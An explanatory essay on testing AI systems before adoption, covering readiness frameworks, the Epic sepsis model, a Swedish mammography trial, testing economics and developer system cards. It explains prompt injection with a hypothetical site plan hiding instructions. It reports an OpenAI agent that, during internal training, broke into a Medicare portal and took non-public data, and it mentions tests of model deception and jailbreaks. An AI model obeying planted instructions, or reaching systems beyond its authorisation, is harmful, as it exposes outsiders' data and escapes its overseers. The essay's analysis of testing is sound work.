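# Testing AI before adoption: the case for it, how outside testing works, and why security tests are hard to standardise

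## What does "AI readiness" mean?

AI readiness means how prepared an organisation is to adopt artificial intelligence, or how prepared a particular AI system is for use. Governments, consultancies and researchers publish questionnaires and scales to measure both. Many of these include some form of testing, in which someone tries the system on realistic tasks, or attacks it, and records what happens before anyone relies on it. Pre-adoption testing takes place before an organisation commits to buying or deploying a system, and only some definitions of readiness include it.

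A city that wants to buy a chatbot to answer residents' questions about building permits needs to know about both itself and the chatbot. It needs to know whether it holds its permit rules in a form that software can search, whether anyone on the staff will notice and correct wrong answers, and whether there is money for the second year. It also needs to examine the whole AI system that residents will deal with. That system includes the model, which is the trained AI at the centre of the product and which the vendor may have licensed from a bigger company. It also includes the model's instructions, the permit documents it searches, its safeguards, its interface and the people who use it. The same model can answer well in one city and badly in another where the rulebook is ten years old.

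Some bodies also rate the AI readiness of whole countries. The pillars in the *AI Readiness Assessment Guide* from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body, are government strategy, regulation, technology, data and infrastructure, economic impact and talent. Testing is not among them, which is unsurprising because the guide assesses countries rather than AI systems that someone is about to adopt.

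Testing is usually described as a capacity that organisations should have. *AI readiness in the public sector*, a guide from Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that works on public purchasing, divides readiness among an institution's leaders, the project team that wants the tool and the procurement staff who buy it. It advises leaders, among other things, to set up safe environments where teams can try AI products and learn from pilots before full deployment. The guide also acknowledges that many public bodies buy AI without most of this in place, and warns that these purchases are more likely to go unused. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, lists testing infrastructure alongside computing and storage in its maturity model, and puts reviews and audits under governance. By either account, a city that has no way to test a chatbot is less ready than one that does, however good the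 chatbot is.

### The Pathway to AI Readiness

*Pathway to AI Readiness* is a set of web pages from the US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for any part of the department at any stage of adopting AI. It divides AI readiness into fourteen headings, one of which is testing and evaluation. Some of the others concern the organisation's resources, such as its data, infrastructure and staff skills. The rest concern how it buys and supervises AI, the models themselves, or their intended use. CDAO recommends an order for working through the pages and invites organisations to change it.

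Under each heading an organisation finds questions to put to itself. The six in CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* ask whether, or how, the organisation:

- has chosen performance measures that suit both the task and the setting;
- tests the components thoroughly and also tests the integrated whole;
- has tools and processes for monitoring performance continuously;
- has clear indicators for retiring a capability, or for making trade-offs in favour of AI;
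- uses evaluation results and changing needs to refine its models and systems;
- documents its results and communicates them across the organisation.

CDAO's other headings cover both senses of readiness. The questions under *Data Quality* and *Workforce Talent* are about gaps in the organisation's data and skills. Those under *Oversight* cover legal compliance, privacy and whether anyone consulted a lawyer at the outset. The *AI Models* heading covers the product, including whether models meet mission-critical criteria for performance, robustness (holding up when conditions change) and auditability.

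The testing page describes checks during system integration and throughout a system's working life, but it does not make a test a condition of purchase. An organisation could answer all six questions well about a product it bought based on a sales demonstration. A test result before signing fits most naturally under *Acquisition*, where CDAO asks whether the organisation has clear criteria for selecting vendors and products. A buyer could make a test one of those criteria. Answering the six questions also requires measures that may not exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a department without standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses.

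The Pathway, a checklist that organisations may take in any order, also predates the Defense Department's push for speed. It expands on an "AI Hierarchy of Needs" that Nextgov's *DOD's new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption of new technologies* (2023) describes as a pyramid, with data quality at the base and assurance and responsible AI among the upper tiers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force", which Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reads as a mandate for wartime speed. By May the office behind the Pathway had turned to carrying out Hegseth's strategy, as one of its officials, Andrew Mapes, explained in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

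### Technology readiness levels and their AI revisions

Engineers had a scale for rating a technology's readiness long before today's chatbots. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first seven technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 1974, and NASA moved to nine in the 1990s. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* explains that at TRL 1 a result from basic research takes its first step towards an application, and at TRL 9 the technology works smoothly inside a larger operational system. Laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, according to the US Government Accountability Office's reference page *Appendix VIII*, and much of the federal government uses the scale to judge programmes in development.

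The scale suits AI badly because AI models can change often. In NASA's example, the space shuttle's fuel cells were at TRL 9, but a proposed major improvement to them would have started again at TRL 1 while the old design kept its rating. Read strictly, that rule would move the permit chatbot back down the scale whenever its vendor made a major change to the model, which may happen several times a year.

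Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI component can reach TRL 7, a prototype working in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A single successful field demonstration proves less for AI than for mechanical systems, which tend to fail in repeatable ways. A target-recognition model, for example, may work well in clear weather and fail in fog. The TRL scale also leaves out data quality, how well people can understand the model's workings, and whether operators know when to trust it.

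Browne and Bailey, who write about military systems, propose five gates that a system must pass before deployment. It needs alignment (it pursues the goals its commanders intend), governance, suitable data, prepared human users and what they call justified confidence. Justified confidence is the testing gate, and it means evidence that the system will do its job reliably and within acceptable risk. This requires measured error rates across varied conditions, including odd and hostile ones, and an understanding of how the system fails. A developer's own faith in the product does not count. Someone must then decide whether the measured risk is tolerable for the job. In their example, a 5% error rate might be acceptable in a system that only makes recommendations but unacceptable in one that controls a weapon. They acknowledge that an AI system may need thousands of simulated trials where a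 physical one needs a few test conditions.

This is an argument more than a finding. When Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024) first tried the five criteria in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, they used hypothetical systems, and those with high TRLs often fell short of the criteria. The exercise therefore illustrates how the two scales can diverge, but not how often they do.

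A later revision keeps the nine steps and ties each one to the setting where the evidence was gathered. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) assign levels 1 to 4 to laboratory conditions, 5 and 6 to realistic or simulated ones, and 7 to 9 to actual operation. Good results on a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems, bring a technology to level 3. For the permit chatbot, a benchmark might be 500 permit questions with agreed answers. A vendor who offers the city only a leaderboard score has therefore offered level 3 evidence. Level 5 requires real, representative data from the intended use, level 7 a prototype running in the real setting, typically as a pilot, and level 9 sustained operation with monitoring.

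Vasquez and colleagues then apply a minimum rule. They check six further matters, among them the legality of the data and the clarity of the use case, and a known defect in any of them caps the result:

final level = min(level the evidence supports, lowest cap from a known defect)

Suppose the chatbot has run in a pilot with real residents, which supports level 7, but nobody has settled whether the vendor may lawfully process past permit applications. If that defect caps the system at level 3, its rating is 3 despite the pilot. The rating also depends on how much the vendor claims. Evidence from one city's permit desk may support a high level for "answers permit questions in this city" and a much lower one for "answers legal questions". This approach is sensible, but Vasquez and colleagues tried their method on graduate theses, so their results bear on how consistently people can label a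 piece of work and provide little evidence about whether high-rated systems fail less often in service. Such scales are multiplying. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026), for example, has nine levels for prompts, the written instructions that steer a model.

All of these rate the technology, though Browne and Bailey also consider its users and governance. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) combine the two senses of readiness by asking whether a specific institution is ready to deploy a specific system at a specific scope. They look at five things: fit with the institution's approvals and daily work, data, capacity for human oversight, money beyond the pilot, and legal basis. They point out that a ministry can score well on a general maturity model and still lack the trained staff or data agreements that a particular system requires.

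The evidence comes from two anonymised projects in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs, as a screening aid. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, then spent more than six months negotiating access to additional schools. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulty. Internal reviewers would not let it go beyond a limited pilot until the team met a list of conditions, including limits on who could see a child's risk score, a route for referring children to qualified staff, and validation against the school system's existing screening practice. The last of these is a test set by the institution. The two cases show how a working model can be held up awaiting approval, but they were reported by people who work in the field they describe, and they cannot establish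 the paper's claim that all five conditions are necessary.

The bluntest version of the argument concerns agents, AI systems that take actions with tools over several steps. The permit chatbot would become one if it filled in applications and booked inspections. "Capability is not production readiness", writes Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*: an agent may do its tasks well under test while nobody has approved its scope, nobody monitors it and nobody can roll it back. He scores agents from 0 to 100 on tested behaviour (E), the quality of the instructions and information around the agent (Q), compliance (C) and governance (G). With equal weights, the overall score is the geometric mean:

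score = (E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

With a geometric mean, one weak result lowers the overall score more than it would with an ordinary average. Scores of 95, 90, 90 and 20 have an average of about 74 but a geometric mean of about 63. Certain defects, such as a critical safety failure, also keep the final score below the release threshold, regardless of the other scores.

The two scoring schemes treat missing evidence differently. Vasquez and colleagues count it as neutral, because they are classifying written descriptions that may simply not mention a point. Bousetouane treats it as a reason to block release. The stricter rule looks right for a buyer, since a vendor has good reason not to mention what it hasn't tested. Bousetouane's validation is less convincing, however, because he checked whether low scores go with failure on unseen traps from his own firm's testing tool, the ProofAgent Harness,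 and did not check for failure in a real setting such as a hospital or a bank.

### Readiness without testing at the centre

Others use the word differently. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, divides readiness into talent, adoption and strategic foresight. Mahmood argues that the government is unready because it hires slowly, pays at most about $250,000 where industry pays far more, and buys software under budget rules that can delay a purchase for months. He treats testing as part of these three areas rather than as an area of its own. He wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, a firmer legal basis and more secure funding. He also wants official guidance on agent security, because some agencies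 are delaying or dropping agents for lack of it. In his account, security work matters mainly because it lets agencies adopt AI sooner.

McClure and Gerdau (2026) argue in *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* that companies learn readiness over years. Their best example is a seat bracket that General Motors designed with AI software. It was 40% lighter and 20% stronger than the original, but it never went into production because the company's suppliers were set up for stamped steel. They also cite interviews by RAND, a research institute, with 65 data scientists and engineers, in which 84% of the industry interviewees named leadership problems as the main cause of failed AI projects. Both authors are consultants, and some of their evidence is weak, such as a small fall in "governance readiness" from 44% to 42% in a Cisco survey. But the bracket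 example shows that a good test result is not enough to establish readiness. The bracket would have passed a strength test, and only a trial that included the factory and its suppliers could have exposed the problem. Companies do not usually think of such a trial as product testing.

Testing is central to many accounts of AI readiness and marginal in others, depending on which problem the writer is concerned with. Writers focus on evidence of performance when they worry that systems will fail in use, and on people, money and habits when they worry that organisations will never get as far as using AI.

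### The basic terms

Several parties could test the city's chatbot. In internal testing, the company that trained the model and the vendor that built the permit product each test their own work. In buyer testing, city staff try the chatbot on questions from last month's permit counter. In third-party testing, also called outside or external testing, the tester is neither the developer nor the buyer; the city might hire a university laboratory, for example. Pre-deployment testing happens before a developer releases a model, regardless of who later buys it, so it differs from the pre-adoption testing a buyer needs. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may have gone through weeks of pre-deployment testing that included no questions about fence heights in this city.

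Red teaming is a deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a system fail or misbehave. A red team working for the city might get the chatbot to invent an exemption from the fire code or reveal another applicant's address. Another attack, prompt injection, requires no conversation with the chatbot. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, so that the system follows them. For example, a builder could upload a site plan with white text on a white background telling the chatbot to confirm that the fee is paid. Mahmood notes that emails and web pages can also carry such instructions, and that researchers have used them to make agents run unauthorised code and send out sensitive files. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim. If the chatbot follows the hidden instructions in 7 of 100 doctored site plans,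 the rate is 7%.

An audit checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports whether it meets them. An auditor might go through the city's privacy rules line by line and report whether the chatbot and its operators comply, whereas a red team looks for anything that goes wrong. Assurance is the whole process of gathering evidence and giving others grounds to rely on a system. It includes tests and audits, as well as explaining them to the city council. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that developers, the organisations that deploy AI and outside firms can all carry out assurance.

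Certification is a formal statement that a person, process or product meets a standard. The UK government considered certifying the individuals who do assurance work and the processes they follow, such as a bias audit. It also considered accreditation, in which a national body confirms that an assurance firm is competent and impartial. The plan did not include certifying AI products themselves. If a vendor tells the city that its chatbot comes with "certified AI assurance", the claim may therefore refer to an auditor's qualification rather than the chatbot. The city should ask who certified what, and against which standard.

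## Why test before buying?

A city about to buy a permit chatbot may have seen a polished demonstration, a leaderboard score and a certificate whose meaning was unclear. The argument for testing before buying is that the city cannot learn from any of these how well the chatbot will answer its residents, and that finding out costs less before the contract is signed than after.

Some of the firmest advocates of testing AI before adoption write about defence. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compare AI for military decisions to a fighter jet, which no military would field without rigorous flight testing. Without credible benchmarks, they write, adoption risks becoming "a faith-based enterprise". A Federation of American Scientists memo on Pentagon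 benchmarking proposes testing before the department awards a contract, requiring vendors to enter their products, and having the department test again after deployment.

Both documents are proposals, and CSIS is promoting its own benchmark suite. Neither bases its case on a purchase that went wrong because the system wasn't tested. But their reasoning applies well beyond defence, and it depends on five premises that a buyer can examine separately.

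### The premises

The argument for testing starts with the buyer knowing less than the vendor. The chatbot's vendor knows which questions its engineers left out of the demonstration and what earlier customers complained about, and the city knows neither. Economists call this asymmetric information, and their standard example is the used car, whose seller has driven it for years. Vendors disclose some of what they know, but they choose what to disclose. An AI vendor may also know its product well and still have no idea how it will do at this particular permit desk, so a test would inform the seller as well as the buyer. CSIS thinks defence companies are in this position, able to offer little beyond marketing claims and demonstrations because nobody has settled how to measure military usefulness.

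Results from elsewhere may also not hold on the buyer's data and with the buyer's staff. CSIS argues that most benchmarks use clean data and unambiguous tasks, and only about 2% of the benchmarking studies it counted concern defence. The Federation of American Scientists describes a US military research programme on autonomous air combat in which expert test pilots could override the AI. They often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. A test of the software alone would have missed that. Permit clerks might also override a good chatbot too early, or they might pass on everything it writes.

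A city has less bargaining power after it signs a contract. Before signing, it can ask for a lower price, insist on a fix or choose another vendor. A year later, it has retrained its clerks and closed the old phone line, and the vendor knows that switching would be hard. This is plausible but has little research behind it. The Federation of American Scientists lists "costly contract revisions" among the risks of buying without benchmarks but gives no figures. The loss of bargaining power also depends on the contract, because a city that can leave after ninety days at no charge keeps most of its leverage.

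Some harms are also permanent. The city can refund a wrong permit fee, but if the chatbot reveals an applicant's home address, the city cannot undo the disclosure. A buyer that can reverse every likely mistake can reasonably learn by using the product, so this reason for testing first does not apply.

Finally, the buyer remains answerable. A vendor can agree to pay damages, but residents will still complain to the city, and the law may give the city duties that it cannot transfer by contract. Similarly, federal health authorities judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, whichever company wrote the sepsis warning software.

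An office choosing a tool to tidy up meeting notes could accept all five premises and still sensibly skip the test. The premises matter most where errors are serious and hard to see. Two medical products show what happens in such cases with and without good evidence.

### A sepsis model that did worse than its developer had reported

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has it. Epic Systems supplies record-keeping software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The software includes a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built the first version on about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity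 of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. By 2021, 170 of its customers, with hundreds of hospitals between them, had the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not have to review it first, as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out.

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA Internal Medicine what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by criteria close to those that federal health bodies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%.

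The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic's own documents reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the team found 0.63.

At the alert threshold Michigan had adopted, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, about one in eight. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of them all.

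Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis, and that the gap arose because the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard while flagging cases that doctors already suspect. Epic reported the "0.76 to 0.83" on its information sheet honestly, but the figure measured something of little use to a hospital.

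A follow-up on 77,000 adults at the same health system supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model appeared accurate when researchers counted predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, by which time their clinicians already suspected it.

Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic argued that each hospital must tune the threshold before use, that Michigan's setting was better suited to a rapid response team screening many patients than to ward doctors and nurses, and that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more than the two-thirds of cases it already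 missed. Tuning also cannot explain the fall in AUC to 0.63, because the AUC does not depend on any one threshold. The 183 patients are a real benefit, but they amount to about one for every 38 hospitalisations that the model flagged, and whether that is worth it depends on how much work each alert makes for a nurse. Epic's insistence on local tuning also supports local testing, since a hospital cannot tune a threshold without checking the results on its own patients.

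Outside validations of the first version at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Differences between the hospitals' patients explain some of this range. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. A cancer hospital that relied on a general hospital's good result would have been misled, even if the general hospital had tested the model properly.

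Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that it had begun work in February 2021, so the Michigan study cannot have prompted the project. The new version uses the current international definition of sepsis, and Epic now recommends training it on a hospital's own data before clinical use, according to documents STAT obtained for *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

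Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found that it beat the old version at every site. The AUC ranged from 0.82 in Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from its own tests. Outside testing can therefore confirm a developer's results, as it did here once Epic had adopted a definition that hospitals could use.

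The differences between sites remained large. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at 14 on the model's 100-point scale, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to use 37. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients whom a lower threshold would catch. False alarms also remained common. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues urge hospitals to validate the model locally before deploying it.

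Their study also contains some of the better evidence that a buyer loses options after adoption. The cleanest comparison would have run both versions silently, with no alerts reaching staff, but the hospitals could not do this because they already depended on the model for patient care. In August 2025, three years after the replacement came out, more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

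In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reported on a randomised trial of Epic's alerts in MetroHealth's emergency department. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors, and they led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes for patients, without an increase in harmful treatment. A model can therefore be a mediocre predictor and still help, if the people who receive its warnings can act on them quickly. A hospital that tested only the AUC might have turned down a useful tool. It most needs to know whether patients do better with the tool than without it.

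### A mammography trial with a proper comparison

CSIS calls tests of that kind uplift studies. They have people do the same task with and without AI and measure the difference, and CSIS wants the Pentagon to make them routine. One of the largest is a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026). Each woman was randomly assigned to have her scan read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. In groups this large, random assignment tends to even out differences in age or health, so a difference in the results probably comes from the AI.

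Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer.

Another outcome was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening had missed. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. For a buyer, this is much stronger evidence that the AI did no harm here than that it helped.

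This is far better evidence than hospitals had for the sepsis model when they adopted it. It compares AI-supported care with ordinary care, and it counts both false alarms and missed cases. It also shows that testing can give a buyer good reason to adopt a system. A screening service that avoided all AI because of the sepsis model would have detected fewer cases.

A clinic elsewhere still has to ask whether the result applies to it. The trial used two radiologists as the comparison. Where only one normally reads each scan, the AI might improve results more but would save much less reading work. The clinic's scanners and patients may also differ. To check, it could run the software on a few thousand of its own past scans with known outcomes and see whether the results look similar, which costs far less than repeating a trial of 106,000 women.

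### What a test is worth

Tests cost money, and some purchases are too safe or too small to justify one. A simple calculation shows which purchases are worth testing. Suppose a good chatbot would gain the city 400,000 over the life of the contract and a bad one would lose it 1,000,000. A test costs 50,000 and passes 90% of good chatbots and 20% of bad ones. The city buys only if the chatbot passes. These figures are invented, but the method works with any others.

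If *p* is the chance that the tool is bad, the average results are:

buy untested = (1 − p) × 400,000 − p × 1,000,000

test first = (1 − p) × 0.9 × 400,000 − p × 0.2 × 1,000,000 − 50,000

| Chance of a bad tool | Buy untested | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 330,000 | 282,000 |
| 10.7% | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 30% | −20,000 | 142,000 |
| 60% | −440,000 | −26,000 |

If there is a 30% chance that the tool is bad, buying it untested loses 20,000 on average, while testing it first gains 142,000. The city could also buy nothing and break even, so testing is worth 142,000 more than the best alternative. At 5%, buying untested is better, because the test still costs 50,000 and sometimes rejects a good tool, and it catches too few bad ones to make up for this. Above roughly 55%, the product is so likely to be bad that the city should skip the test and look elsewhere.

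The hardest number to estimate is *p*, because a city buying its first chatbot has no record to consult and the vendor will suggest something close to zero. But the city does not need a precise figure. Both formulas are linear in *p*, so only the city's average estimate matters. If it thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely, the average is 17.5%, well above the break-even point of 10.7%, so it should test.

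The quality of the test matters as much as its price. If the city relied instead on a free vendor demonstration that 90% of good tools and 90% of bad tools would pass, it would lose 18,000 on average at a 30% chance of a bad tool. That is almost exactly what it would lose by buying without a test.

The most common complaint about testing is delay. Mahmood argues that AI advances so quickly that a few months' wait could make a purchase obsolete, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) makes a similar point about pilots, which may be overtaken by better systems before they reach full scale. Suppose testing takes three months and the 400,000 would have come in evenly over two years. By waiting, the city loses an eighth of each good tool's value, or 50,000. If the loss from a bad tool stays the same, the break-even point rises from 10.7% to about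 15%. Delay therefore makes some tests not worth doing, but the case for testing a risky product still holds.

Mahmood's example of delay is the Pentagon's budget rules, which have nothing to do with testing. A buyer could run a short test while the lawyers work on the contract. Rapid obsolescence is also a reason to avoid long contracts, because a product that will be out of date in six months is a poor thing to buy for three years. It is a better reason to choose a test that the city can cheaply repeat each time the vendor changes the model, such as a benchmark of permit questions.

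Small buyers have a stronger objection to testing. A town a tenth the size of the city would have a tenth of the gain and a tenth of the loss, but the test would still cost 50,000. At a 30% chance of a bad tool, the town would lose 30,800 on average by testing first and 2,000 by buying untested, so it would be better off doing neither. Small buyers are also short of expertise. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that after the Michigan study, an editorial in the same journal urged health systems to employ data scientists who could evaluate such models. A rural clinic probably can't do that, though a big teaching hospital can. Brookings found that large US federal agencies reported an average of 211 uses of AI each in 2025 and small ones reported five, which leaves a small agency little chance to build up experience.

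Sharing the cost is the obvious remedy. If ten such towns split one test, each pays 5,000, and testing first gains each of them 14,200. But results from elsewhere may not hold locally, and the sepsis model shows that this worry is serious. The sensible compromise is probably to share the expensive part, such as attacks on the chatbot's security, and for each town to spend an afternoon asking the product its own permit questions. A town that can't do that can still ask for the right to end the contract early.

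### Pilots

Real use often teaches more than a separate test, so some would skip the test and run a pilot project instead. A list of questions would never have shown that test pilots override a system too soon when it is working properly. In the school project that Legara and colleagues describe, most of the time went into access agreements rather than the model. Vasquez and colleagues also rank evidence from pilot projects above laboratory evidence.

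A pilot counts as pre-adoption testing only if the buyer has not yet committed to the system and has decided what result would make it stop. Otherwise, it is an early start on deployment. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal AI uses with a known status were in a pilot or another pre-deployment stage, but that figure does not measure how many of the agencies had set a standard for dropping them.

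Pilots also expose real people to the product. This is tolerable for a chatbot that suggests the wrong form, provided a clerk checks it, but much less so for a system that may miss a dying patient. Hospitals can instead do a silent run, in which the model scores patients in the background, nobody sees the scores, and the hospital later compares them with what happened. The four health systems in the 2026 study did this with the old sepsis model after switching to the new one. A silent run gives a buyer results from its own data with almost no risk to patients, though it cannot show how staff would respond to the alerts. It is therefore safer to test on old records or in a silent run first, and move to a limited pilot if the results are good.

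### Failures after a pass, and the Medicare portal breach

Systems that pass testing can still fail in use. In the calculation above, with a 30% chance of a bad tool, 69 tools in 100 pass and 6 of those 69 are bad. If the city tests carefully and buys a tool that passes, it still has about a 9% chance of having bought a bad one.

Rare failures are harder still to catch. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice once in every 10,000 answers. A test of 500 questions has about a 5% chance of producing even one such answer. If a hundred cities each handle 20,000 questions a year, they would together get about 200 such answers a year. No affordable test before purchase can find the failures that will appear in use on that scale. The vendor may also change the model after the city has signed.

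An incident in Australia shows how much then depends on someone reporting the failure. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health institute. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the later events using emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach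 nine days after the email. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

The agent in this case was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which also apologises for the company's response, says the breach happened "during internal training and evaluation". Services Australia had not bought the agent and had no opportunity to test it, so the case is poor evidence about whether pre-adoption tests work. It strongly suggests that a developer's own testing can harm outsiders, and that the developer may be the only party able to see what happened.

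The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly found that AI developers have the clearest view of their models' behaviour and emerging risks, and that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines. News came on 10 November that Australia would make AI breach reporting mandatory and create a regulator (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026).

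Buyers need reports of failures after adoption as well as tests before it, because the next buyer can use those reports before signing. Critics sometimes treat such failures as proof that pre-adoption tests are pointless, but reports of them can improve later tests. If the first ten cities report what their chatbots got wrong and how many questions they answered in all, the eleventh can estimate *p* realistically and write a test aimed at the known weaknesses. The total matters because twenty errors in a thousand answers call for a different decision than twenty in a million.

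Such reports are often missing. Pew notes that nobody had to report centrally when faulty AI led to poor care, so a hospital considering the sepsis tool in 2020 could not look up how it had performed elsewhere. Rules alone do not guarantee the information either. US federal agencies must describe the testing and monitoring behind their high-impact uses of AI, but Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required details. A city consulting these records before buying AI would often find them incomplete.

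## What do developers test and report themselves?

A city researching a permit chatbot before buying it may find far more information about the underlying model than about the chatbot itself. The model's developer may have published more than seventy pages on its tests, while the chatbot's vendor may have published a single percentage or nothing at all.

### What a system card covers

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model before release and gives the results. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, alongside its flagship model at the time. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November with two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

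The scores people quote come from capability benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) and 100% on ExploitBench (cybersecurity). These scores show a very strong model, but they are at or so near the maximum that the same benchmarks can hardly measure further improvement. The mathematics score is also of little use to a permit desk, which needs no mathematics beyond calculating the floor area of a garage.

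Other capability tests measure dangerous skills, so a high score is a warning. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has thresholds called High and Critical. The GPT-6.2 card applies them to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity and to AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the rating to the model's potential to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

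Misuse tests measure how a model responds when someone asks for help with something harmful. Testers have to count both the harmful requests a model helps with and the harmless ones it refuses, because a model that refused everything would be useless. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real use and from human red teamers. It reports that the model handled unsafe requests more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports separate results for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some of these tests use a fixed list of prompts, and others run over several turns of conversation. A fixed list makes it easy to compare models, but it doesn't test them against an attacker who changes approach after failing.

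The security tests include prompt injection, the trick used in the doctored site plan. A good result is reassuring about the model, but the city's risk also depends on which files the vendor lets the chatbot read and what the chatbot can do after reading them.

Tests of honesty and of staying within authorised tasks have become a large part of these cards. In one, OpenAI gives the model a broken search tool and checks whether it deceives the user about the failure. Others check whether the model respects warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer. Another places a honeypot, a planted opportunity to misbehave, in a difficult hacking exercise. The test closest to what a buyer might do is a simulation based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The company uses it to try to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real work. The design is sensible, but the forecast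 covers the model's behaviour with OpenAI's own staff, who are unlike the users a buyer may serve, such as people applying for permission to build a porch.

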